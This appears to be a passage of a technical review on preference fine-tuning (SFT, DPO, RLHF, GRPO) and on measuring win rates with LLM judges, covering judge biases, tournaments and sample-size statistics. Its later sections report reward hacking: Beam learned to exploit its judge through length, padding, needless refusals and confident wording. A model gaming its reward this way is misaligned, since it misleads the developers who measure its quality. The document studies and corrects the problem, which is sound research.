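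Drawing fresh samples at every update removes this difference. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) cites a result by Davis and Recht that several popular reinforcement learning methods, given right-or-wrong rewards, maximise an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. For filtered SFT, the function depends on how the developer handles failures. Suppose the current model makes one attempt per prompt against a fixed anchor, and the developer discards the attempts that lose and weights the rest equally. The average update then follows the gradient of plain win rate. If the developer instead resamples each prompt until the model wins, the update follows the gradient of the log of that prompt's win rate.

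The second procedure gives hard prompts more weight. It multiplies the gradient by 10 for a prompt with a 10% win rate, but by only 1.1 for one with a 90% win rate. The loss on each example is still ordinary SFT, but requiring one winning example for every prompt changes the objective to the average log of each prompt's win rate, which isn't an h-win rate.

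## Estimating the win rate of a trained model

The win rates in the three-response example come from known preference probabilities. For a real model, a developer has to estimate the win rate from a limited number of comparisons, usually judged by another language model. Adding prompts reduces the sampling error in this estimate, but not the error caused by differences between the judge's verdicts and human preferences.

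### The procedure

1. Set aside prompts that played no part in training and that resemble the ones users will send.
2. Sample a fresh response to each prompt from the model and another from the anchor.
3. Show each pair to the judge twice, without names and with the order swapped.
4. Score the pair 1 if the model wins both times, 0 if it loses both times and 0.5 otherwise.
5. Average the scores. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average.

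The two orders of a pair don't count as separate observations, so 100 pairs judged twice give 100 scores.

### How many prompts

Near a win rate of 50%, a yes/no verdict has a standard deviation of 0.5. A win rate estimated from n independent verdicts then has a standard error of 0.5/√n, or 5 percentage points for 100 verdicts. A measured win rate of 55% on 100 prompts has a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 65%.

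The table shows roughly how many prompts a developer needs before the interval is likely to exclude 50%.

| True win rate | Prompts for a 50% chance | Prompts for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 1,070 | 2,180 |
| 55% | 385 | 785 |
| 60% | 96 | 196 |

In the three-response example, perfect SFT raises the win rate to 53.5%. A test with 100 yes/no verdicts would detect that gain only about 11% of the time.

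Comparing two trained models against the same anchor on separate sets of prompts takes about twice as many prompts per model as estimating one model's win rate to the same precision, because both estimates have sampling error. Using the same prompts and anchor responses for both models usually reduces the number needed, because the two estimates then have some of their error in common. Extra samples on the same prompt help less than new prompts, because they don't reduce the error that comes from variation between prompts.

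### What the judge adds

A test with a model judge measures how often that judge prefers the trained model's responses. If the judge reverses a fifth of human verdicts at random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%. A true lead of 3 points shrinks to 1.8, so the test needs almost 3,000 prompts instead of the 1,070 in the table. Systematic errors are worse because they can change which model wins, and adding prompts makes the wrong result look more certain.

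*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five judges on 4,000 comparisons among nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. Kendall's rank correlation between the judges' rankings and the voters' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Of the 36 pairs of systems, the two best judges each ordered 2 differently from the voters, and the worst ordered 15 differently.

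Han and Kim also tested how many verdicts a judge needed to identify the human favourite reliably, using 23 pairs of systems with clear human preferences. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while human votes needed at least 50 on eight of them. Even with 100 verdicts, GPT-6 Luna did not reliably identify the favourite on 16 pairs. A good judge can thus be less noisy than individual voters, but a poor one may not identify their favourite however many verdicts it gives. But agreement with Arena voters doesn't prove that a judge is right, and nine systems are too few to rank judges in general.

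Judges may differ partly because they use different criteria. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that the verdict on subjective tasks can depend on which criteria the judge chooses and how it weighs them. Judges may also favour related models. Three of Han and Kim's five judges favoured their own provider's systems more than human voters did.

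### Position bias

Many judges choose a response partly because of where it appears. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports swap tests, in which a judge sees each pair of responses in both orders, on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever response came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in only one. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict in 142 comparisons, of which 68 favored the second position and 38 the first.

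The direction of the bias can also change between tests. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second response on SummEval, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first on 21 of 29 questions. The second test is very small, but the difference is a reason not to apply a correction from one task to another.

Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders removes the advantage of position but can understate real differences. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models the judge's log-odds of preferring the response shown first as its score minus the other's, plus a constant b. Suppose the better response leads by one point, so the judge would prefer it 73% of the time without position bias. If b = 2, the judge prefers it 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, for an average of 61%.

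Cai and colleagues therefore estimate b separately for each judge and remove it before calculating preferences. This requires a connected set of comparisons and, in the simplest case, at least one pair shown in both orders. Their correction assumes that position adds the same amount to the log-odds of every pair. Swapping the order of the responses avoids favoring either of two equal responses without that assumption.

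### Preference for length

If a judge favours longer answers, developers can easily raise the measured win rate by making the model's answers longer. The size of this preference varies. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) calls the preference mild in its data, where the longer response won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. That figure doesn't isolate length bias, because longer responses may also be better.

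*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for response length to the AlpacaEval benchmark. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two responses. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging the new predictions gives the length-controlled win rate. If a model's log-odds of winning are 0.8 and length accounts for 0.6 of that in the regression, its win rate falls from 69% to 55%.

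*RainbowPO* reports that the correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, which supports using the correction to rank general chat models. But the corrected figure estimates the win rate if responses had equal lengths, and users will receive them at their actual lengths. The correction also treats the whole estimated effect of length as bias, so it can penalise a model whose extra detail people want. The plain win rate and the average response length should appear beside the corrected figure.

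### Inconsistent and cyclic verdicts

A judge can give different verdicts on the same comparison even when the order of the responses stays the same. Han and Kim ran some comparisons three times, each time combining the verdicts from both orders. All three results matched in 81% of cases for GPT-6 Luna and in every case for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Repeating verdicts reduces this noise, but a judge can give the same verdict every time and still be inaccurate.

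Cycles in a judge's preferences can also make models' rankings depend on the baseline opponent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this on AlpacaEval, where judges' preferences were not always transitive. Playing every model against every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena from 82.1% to 86.3%. Because the number of pairings grows quickly (20 models make 190), they also propose a tournament that chooses opponents as it goes along.

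A tournament still involves a choice of anchor, which is effectively the field of competitors. When every pair of models is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the models by their average win rate against the others, so adding or removing a model can change the order.

### Responses that exploit the judge

A judge's score can be over-optimised in the same way as a learned reward. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* tested selection by a learned reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. When one reward model chose the best of 256 responses from Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than with a single sample, even though the selected responses' scores kept rising with the number of samples. With a better-matched scorer, the same procedure raised accuracy by 3.1 points.

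The experiment used reward models and correct answers, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a judge comparing chat responses.

### Judges calibrated to the spread of preferences

A judge that always gives the majority's verdict can still rank models wrongly, because it treats a 60% preference as unanimous. In the three-response example, a model that always gives B has a true win rate of 0.500, while one that gives A a quarter of the time and C otherwise has 0.523. A majority judge would measure their win rates as 0.650 and 0.388.

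*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains judges to state the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer a response. One method uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is a single verdict, 1 if the response is preferred and 0 if not. If 60% of annotators prefer the response, the expected reward is highest at p = 0.6. A judge can therefore learn the spread of preferences from data with only one verdict per pair.

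For the model Gemma-2-9B, this training reduced the mean squared error of the stated probabilities to 0.076, from 0.126 when Li and colleagues prompted the untrained judge to state its confidence. Temperature scaling, which divides the judge's log-odds by one fitted constant, achieved much of this improvement with less computation, reaching 0.084. Across their experiments, training also improved consistency by between 7% and 81% when the order of the responses changed.

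However, the target probabilities came from Gemini-2.5-Flash responding as different invented people. So the experiment shows that a judge can learn a spread of preferences, but not that this spread matches the spread in a human population.

DIAL, a method from Cai and colleagues, does use a limited number of human comparisons. It finds patterns that several judges share and uses the comparisons to decide how to combine them. When people's scores fit d such patterns, the expected excess loss from n human comparisons is about d/(2n), compared with (N − 1)/(2n) when N items' scores are estimated from human comparisons alone. With 20 items and three patterns, the loss is about a sixth as large. If people's scores don't fit the patterns, some error remains no matter how many human comparisons are used, so DIAL adjusts how much it relies on the judges.

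### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer should choose between DPO checkpoints by their win rate on held-out prompts, because a checkpoint with a lower DPO loss can have a lower win rate. Zhang and Ranganath recommend this for direct alignment algorithms in general, based on their theory and other researchers' results. They did not run a separate comparison of ways to select checkpoints.

When a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate, that measurement tends to overstate the checkpoint's true win rate. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%, and the developer tests each with 100 verdicts. If the errors are independent, the best checkpoint will score 57.7% on average. If the checkpoints share prompts and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will still average about 55.4%. The developer can remove this bias by retesting the chosen checkpoint on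 new prompts and reporting that result.

The judge's biases can still affect the win rate when the prompts are new. A checkpoint may have won because its answers fit the biases of the judge used to select it, especially if that judge also supplied the training signal. The final win rate should therefore come from people or from a different judge that the developer has checked against human votes.

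Using a judge from a different provider does not by itself make conclusions reliable. On Han and Kim's 23 clear pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each judged 22 correctly and made the same mistake on the remaining pair. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven of them. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree made the conclusions more reliable, with seven of eight correct, but left 15 pairs undecided.

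A developer can also keep the starting model unless there is strong evidence that changing it would help. The best-of-N paper tested such a rule for choosing N. In the Qwen experiment where a single sample was best, picking the N with the highest estimated accuracy did harm in 73% to 77% of runs, depending on the estimator. Requiring the lower confidence bound on the improvement to be above zero reduced this to between 1% and 14%. However, the rule also lost some of the gain when a larger N helped.

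### Estimating win rate from stored comparisons

A developer may have thousands of human verdicts on an old model's responses and want to know how a new model would perform. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, study three ways to reuse such data:

- **Prediction:** Fit a preference model to the stored verdicts and apply it to the new model's responses. Any error in the preference model carries over to the estimate.
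- **Reweighting:** Multiply each stored result by the new model's probability of the response divided by the old model's. This needs no preference model, but a few large weights can dominate the result.
- **Doubly robust estimation:** Start with the prediction, then use reweighted results to correct its errors. The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the weights are right.

Bhargava and colleagues measure how often people prefer the response a model ranks first among its own, so their value isn't a win rate against an outside anchor. The same methods can estimate that win rate if each record compares the old model's response with the anchor's. If the anchor changes too, its responses also need weights.

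Reweighting works only if the old model could have produced every response the new one gives. Even then, the data become less useful as the models diverge. The table shows how useful 1,000 records from the reference model in the three-response example are for evaluating other models. The effective number of records is 1,000 divided by the average squared weight.

| New model | Probabilities of A, B and C | Largest weight | Effective records |
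|---|---|---|---|
| SFT target | 0.174, 0.500, 0.326 | 1.74 | 935 |
| RLHF target, β = 1 | 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 | 5.4 | 316 |
| "Always A" | 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 100 |

Long responses make the problem much worse because each response's weight is a product over its tokens. One of Kruzhilov's DPO runs ended with a KL divergence of 0.54 per token. At that distance, a typical weight for a 100-token response would be around e^54, or 10^23. Reweighting stored comparisons is therefore of little use on its own for evaluating such a model.

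Best-of-N sampling is an easier case because its weights can't exceed N. The weights also depend only on a response's rank by score, so a developer can estimate them by drawing and scoring more responses, without knowing any response's probability. The best-of-N paper uses this to build a doubly robust estimator for models available only through an API.

In its GSM8K experiment, each of 3,973 prompts had one response with a known result. The effective sample size was 3,973 at N = 1 but only about 25 at N = 256. The doubly robust estimates remained nearly unbiased, but their nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time at N = 256. The prediction-only intervals never contained it. The experiment measured correctness rather than preference, but the same calculation could use stored verdicts against a fixed anchor instead.

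*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) uses a related correction to rank models from stored preferences, including ties. The method can use a model judge's predictions, and it indicates which new comparisons to collect when the budget for human labels is limited.

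## Comparing the methods in training runs

Zhang and Ranganath rank RLHF first, DPO second and SFT third by their theoretical properties, and in reverse order by how easily training reaches the intended result. Their evidence is an experiment comparing each trained model's win rate with that of its target distribution. RLHF and DPO have a better target than SFT, but RLHF fell well short of it.

### How the experiment worked

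Zhang and Ranganath started from Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They followed the same procedure on two datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH):

1. Fine-tune the base model on every response in the dataset, winners and losers alike. The result is the initial model, which also serves as the reference model and the anchor.
2. Fine-tune another copy of the base model on the human preferences, to act as a judge.
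3. Replace the human labels with the judge's.
4. Train the initial model on the new labels with SFT, DPO or direct win rate optimisation.
5. Sample answers to 100 test prompts, and have the same judge compare them with the initial model's answers.

The judge replaces the labellers throughout, so its probabilities are by definition the true preference probabilities. Zhang and Ranganath could therefore calculate what each target should achieve, and train on the true probabilities to see whether estimation errors matter. The judge matched 68.8% of the held-out human labels. They then made its preferences stronger by multiplying its log-odds by five, which turns a 60% preference into 88% and a 70% preference into 98.6%.

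For direct win rate optimisation, they varied three things:

- the function h: identity, log or log-odds
- the penalty β: 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1
- the source of the preference probabilities: a learned pairwise model, a learned reward model or the judge itself

That makes 36 combinations per dataset. RLHF is the combination of log-odds with a reward model. All the runs used the PPO implementation in TRL, a public software library, with a batch size of 128 and mostly default settings. Each update compared one response from the current model with one from the initial model, except in RLHF, which doesn't need the response from the initial model.

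### Win rates of RLHF, DPO and SFT

SFT matched the win rate that its theorem predicts. DPO matched its prediction when β was large but fell short when β was small. RLHF fell well short of its prediction on OpenAssistant, the dataset for which Zhang and Ranganath plot the predictions. Lowering β did not steadily raise RLHF's win rate, although in theory it should. The table gives RLHF's win rates and those of runs that used the judge's true log-odds instead of a reward model.

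| β | OpenAssistant, RLHF | OpenAssistant, true log-odds | HH, RLHF | HH, true log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 62.1% | 49.6% | 70.5% | 42.0% |
| 0.01 | 64.0% | 44.3% | 63.9% | 55.1% |
| 0.1 | 66.7% | 53.7% | 69.4% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 58.5% | 46.2% | 54.6% | 48.6% |

RLHF's best result on OpenAssistant, 66.7%, is about the most that one round of SFT on winning responses could achieve even in theory.

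The true log-odds did worse than the reward model in all eight comparisons. Part of the difference could come from noise, because the log-odds runs also sampled a response from the anchor. But when Zhang and Ranganath kept the anchor's reward in the RLHF objective, the reward model still did better in seven of the eight. The sharpened judge's log-odds can be very large, and a learned reward may be smoother and so easier to optimise. With plain win rate, the true probabilities sometimes helped a lot. At β = 0.01 on OpenAssistant, they gave a win rate of 66.7%, compared with 52.0% for the reward model.

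One run on HH used plain win rate, the true preference probabilities and β = 1. Its target distribution can't have a win rate below 50%, because it only moves probability towards responses with a higher average preference. The trained model's win rate was 45.1%. Optimisation must have failed, because neither the choice of h nor an error in the preference estimates can explain that result. In 19 of the 72 runs in the main comparison, the trained model lost to the initial model more often than it won.

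### What predicted a good result

No design choice was reliably better than the others. The table shows the published win rates, averaged over all runs that share a setting.

| Setting | OpenAssistant | HH |
|---|---|---|
| h = identity | 57.1% | 62.2% |
| h = log-odds | 56.2% | 57.0% |
| h = log | 59.7% | 46.2% |
| Pairwise model | 58.2% | 57.8% |
| Reward model | 59.3% | 55.9% |
| True probabilities | 55.6% | 51.7% |
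| β = 0.001 | 58.5% | 54.6% |
| β = 0.01 | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| β = 0.1 | 61.1% | 58.5% |
| β = 1 | 53.7% | 52.5% |

The log function was the best choice of h on OpenAssistant and the worst on HH. The true probabilities had the lowest average on both datasets, although they define the best target.

Training loss was a better guide to win rate. Zhang and Ranganath tested the rank correlation between the two across all the runs and obtained a p-value of 8.27 × 10⁻⁵. By comparison, the p-values were 0.133 for β, 0.968 for the source of the preference probabilities, and 0.54 or higher for each pair of h functions. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that how well a run optimises its objective matters more than which objective it uses.

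A small p-value is evidence that a relationship exists, but it doesn't measure how strong the relationship is. With 72 runs, this p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 in magnitude, so the ranking by training loss accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking by win rate. The losses have different scales for different h and β, which probably weakens the correlation. The correlation also doesn't establish causation, since some settings may be both easier to optimise and better for other reasons.

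### Why win rate is hard to optimise

Policy gradients are noisy. In the three-response example, the expected gradient for A's number at the start of training is 0.037, but an estimate from one pair has a standard deviation of 0.106. Averaging 128 pairs would reduce the standard deviation to 0.009 if they all came from the same prompt. In a real batch the prompts differ, so each update combines weak evidence from many prompts.

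A good response may also be too rare in the model's samples to learn from. If the initial model gave A once in a thousand times, there would be an 88% chance that 128 samples for that prompt contained no A. SFT and DPO can learn from a stored example of A, so the model doesn't have to produce one first.

Win rate training is slow for rare responses even without noise, because the gradient for a response is proportional to its probability. Suppose a model gives C 99.8% of the time and A and B 0.1% each. The win rate gradient for A's logit is then 0.0005. The SFT gradient is A's share of the winning examples minus its current probability. This comes to 0.173, about 370 times as large. SFT therefore recovers quickly from a bad starting point where policy gradient training makes little progress, even though SFT's final target is worse.

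The signal also weakens when responses are about equally preferred. Suppose a model gives two responses equally often and labellers prefer one of them 60% of the time. With one verdict per pair, it takes about 100 pairs before the noise in the average gradient is as small as the signal. If the preference is 51%, it takes about 10,000. A judge that reports exact probabilities removes the noise of individual verdicts, but the gradient for the 51% preference is still a tenth as large as for the 60% preference.

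Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports evidence of the same effect in much larger runs. Beam is an open-weight model that has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Its developers trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that samples a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It therefore needs no separate network to estimate expected reward, but a group whose responses all get the same reward provides no training signal.

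Reflection AI predicts that average reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards within a group. The developers fitted one constant on a single run, and the formula's predictions then had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. When they predicted from only the best reward the starting model reaches in several attempts, the correlation was 0.46. The rewards covered safety and instruction following as well as preferences, so the result concerns reinforcement learning in general.

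The starting model also mattered in a way that its initial preference score did not show. Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in its fine-tuning examples to be shorter and less formulaic. The initial score did not change, but the score then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe.

### Limits of the 2025 experiment

The experiment shows that RLHF can fail because of poor optimisation, but it used only one small model and one PPO implementation, so it can't show how often this happens. Zhang and Ranganath chose one of three learning rates using OpenAssistant, then used it for every objective on both OpenAssistant and HH. Rewards based on log-odds are much larger than rewards based on plain win rate, so a learning rate that suits one may not suit the other.

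How they chose checkpoints may also have lowered the results. For PPO they kept the checkpoint with the best policy loss. That loss reflects how the latest update changed the probabilities of responses that did better or worse than expected, and it can improve while the average reward doesn't. For DPO they used the initial model's training configuration, which selected checkpoints by validation loss. According to their theory, validation loss doesn't reliably predict DPO's win rate.

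Sharpening the judge has the same effect on RLHF's ideal target as dividing β by five. It also widens the spread of average preferences, which raises the win rate that SFT can reach. The results could differ with labellers who disagree more.

With only 100 test prompts, many differences between runs are within the margin of error. The stated uncertainties are about 1 to 4 percentage points on OpenAssistant and up to 2 points on HH. Three HH runs with different settings have the same win rate (69.94%) and the same uncertainty (0.99). The models may have ended up giving the same few answers, or the table may contain an error.

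The same judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment avoids the common problem of a mismatch between the training signal and the evaluation. It is therefore a clean test of optimisation, but it doesn't test whether people would prefer the trained models.

### Win rates within a group

Several recent systems replace the reward model's score with pairwise comparisons of responses. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to image generation in *Pref-GRPO*. They argue that reward models give nearly identical scores to similar images, and that GRPO magnifies the tiny differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. In their runs with the image model FLUX.1-dev, one reward model's scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and image quality began to collapse around step 160. Training on another reward model, UnifiedReward, made the images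 unnaturally dark.

Pref-GRPO samples eight images per prompt and has a pairwise model compare every pair. Each image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues also tested a halfway version that kept UnifiedReward's scores but converted them to win rates within the group. They used GenEval and their own benchmark, UniGenBench, to measure how well the images followed instructions.

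| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Pairwise verdicts (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Converting the scores also reduced the drift towards dark images, so Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key to stability. But the conversion accounts for only 12% of Pref-GRPO's advantage in measured quality over the raw scores on UniGenBench, and 26% on GenEval. The rest came from switching to a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think. The experiment doesn't show whether that judge did better because it compares pairs or because it is a better model.

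The explanation based on magnified gaps is also incomplete, because win rates magnify small gaps too. Suppose four images score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. After GRPO's normalisation, their rewards are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Their win rates within the group are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which normalise to the same four numbers. The methods differ only when the scores are unevenly spaced. If the last image scores 3.10 instead, its normalised score rises to 1.70 and the other three bunch together, while the win rates don't change. Converting to win rates limits the influence of outliers, but it doesn't distinguish trivial differences from real ones.

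*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same conversion for language models. The best of eight responses gets a reward of 2, the worst gets −2 and the others are evenly spaced between them. Without ties, a response's win rate within its group depends only on its rank, so GOPO is the halfway version of Pref-GRPO with rewards on a slightly larger scale.

In runs on summarisation and chat with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward in fewer steps. At that point, a judge preferred GOPO's responses to those of the fully trained GRPO model 52% of the time. The larger scale of GOPO's updates may explain part of its speed. Choi and colleagues prove that, with eight responses, the random part of GOPO's gradient has an average squared size 1.71 times that of GRPO's, and they link the larger updates to a steeper rise in KL divergence. A higher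 learning rate might give GRPO some of the same benefit.

Comparing every pair of images requires more judging. In Pref-GRPO, it raised the time to compute rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step with eight images, and from 5 to 22 seconds with 16. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. Random reversals leave the expected order of the images intact, so this test doesn't show how the method handles systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit.

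### Tournaments

A tournament needs fewer comparisons than a full set of pairs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports with the help of web search. For each question, training worked as follows:

1. Sample eight reports from the current model and shuffle them into groups of two or four.
2. Have a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, pick the better half of each group, using criteria written for that question.
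3. Give each winner a point and send it to the next round.
4. Stop when one report remains, or two if the groups have four members.
5. Repeat the tournament up to eight times, add up the points, and rescale them so that the best report gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

With groups of two, one tournament takes seven verdicts, while judging every pair takes 28. Training took 68 hours in total with three repeats of the tournament, 89 hours with a baseline that judged every pair, and about 11 hours with separate scores. Yang and colleagues took the idea for the every-pair baseline from ArenaRL, a 2026 tournament method.

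A tournament also rewards different behaviour. If the judge follows a strict ranking, the eight responses receive these rewards on average:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over all pairs | 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Points in groups of two, rescaled | 1 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The tournament concentrates the reward on the best response, much as best-of-n sampling does. A response has to beat several opponents in a row to collect more points, so its expected reward isn't an average over opponents and the objective isn't an h-win rate.

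On Deep Research Bench, a benchmark for research reports, the best tournament setting scored 55.1 after two passes through the training data. The pairwise baseline scored 50.6, and the best method based on separate scores scored 50.7. But Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings and report a single run of each. The ten averaged 51.8, only 1.2 points above the pairwise baseline. The setting that scored highest after two passes had scored lowest after one. The setting with three repeats scored highest after one pass, at 52.3, but dropped to 47.8 after the second. Differences of a few points could therefore be chance. The main evaluation also used the same judge model as training, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge.

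### Verdicts against a fixed anchor

Reflection AI trained Beam's conversational behaviour by comparing its responses with a fixed reference answer for each prompt. To get this answer, the developers generated candidates with several other models and kept one that passed checks for being accurate and up to date. A judge then compared each of Beam's responses with the reference answer on nine attributes, including correctness, focus and tone. It gave one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which the developers mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1.

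They also tried two other kinds of reward. When they scored each response on its own, the scores within every group covered only about a quarter of the available range, which left little to learn from. When they used the log-odds of the judge's preference, tiny differences between responses, or none at all, earned near-maximum rewards. This is what log-odds would produce with an overconfident judge.

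The reward differs from a plain win rate because it counts a strong preference more than a slight one. For each prompt, the developers put the anchor in the same position in every comparison. If any advantage from position adds the same amount to every response's reward, GRPO removes it when subtracting the group's average.

### Fixed opponents and the model's own samples

The systems optimise different things, depending on the opponent.

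| Training runs | Opponent | Reward for a response |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ranganath | A response from the initial model (none in RLHF) | h of the preference probability |
| Reflection AI | One fixed response per prompt | Five-level verdict |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven other images from the current model | Share of comparisons won |
| Yang and colleagues | Seven other responses from the current model | Tournament points |

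Training against a fixed anchor raises the model's win rate over that anchor. Training against the model's own samples is self-play, so there is no fixed win rate to maximise, and the goal can only be a model that no opponent beats.

A fixed anchor can become too easy to beat. Suppose a model beats the anchor 95% of the time and the judge gives only wins and losses. In about 66% of groups of eight responses, all eight will win, and those groups provide no signal. Groups would also provide no signal if the anchor always won. Reflection AI found that with weak anchors, rewards were close to the maximum from the start, and with anchors from mid-sized models, they were close to it by the end of training.

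Comparing responses with the model's own samples avoids this loss of signal, because some response always ranks first. But the rewards are spread just as widely when the responses are equally good and the ranking is mostly noise.

Comparing the model's own samples with each other also makes progress harder to measure, because the average win rate in a complete set of pairwise comparisons is always 50%, however good or bad the responses become. Yang and colleagues therefore relied on a separate benchmark to tell whether their models were improving. With a fixed anchor, the average reward can rise, and a developer can check whether an independent measure also rises.

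### Exploiting the judge

Beam's first recipe failed because the model learned to exploit its judge. The model's score in a separate automated evaluation peaked early and then collapsed. The developers switched to a stronger judge and stronger anchors, but the score still levelled off early. The score rose throughout training only after they also corrected for specific ways of gaming the reward.

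The developers made several corrections for what the model had learned to do. The judge favoured longer responses, so they subtracted a penalty for length. They also added one grader that penalised padding, such as unnecessary follow-up questions and self-validation, and another that penalised withholding an answer, for instance by asking for clarification or refusing without good reason. They weighted each fault according to how often the grader was right when it flagged one, based on human labels.

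Other judged rewards had similar weaknesses. To discourage guessing on factual questions, Reflection AI first used five reward levels that gave more credit for confident correct answers than for hedged ones. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit that. Reflection AI then switched to three levels, for a correct answer, an admission of not knowing and a wrong answer, and tightened the judge's instructions.

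Pairwise verdicts limit how much reward a single mistake can earn, but the model still has an incentive to repeat it. If a judge prefers longer answers and the model's samples are compared with each other, the longest answer in each group keeps winning, however long the answers get. If the samples are compared with a fixed anchor instead, the incentive to write longer answers fades once every answer is long enough to win.

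Reflection AI used human judgement as the main safeguard. Every two weeks, the developers had five annotators rate each pair of the latest model's responses to 200 to 300 prompts, and used the ratings to recalibrate the judge. People cared most about coverage of the question in early versions, but staying focused became more important in later ones, so a judge fitted only to the early responses would have kept rewarding coverage too heavily.

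In the end, the automated evaluation predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2, a competing open-weight model, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. If that test was the same size as the regular ones, its standard error was probably around 3 points, so such a close match is partly luck. Still, a large gap between the judge and the raters probably doesn't remain, at least for the kinds of prompts in the test.
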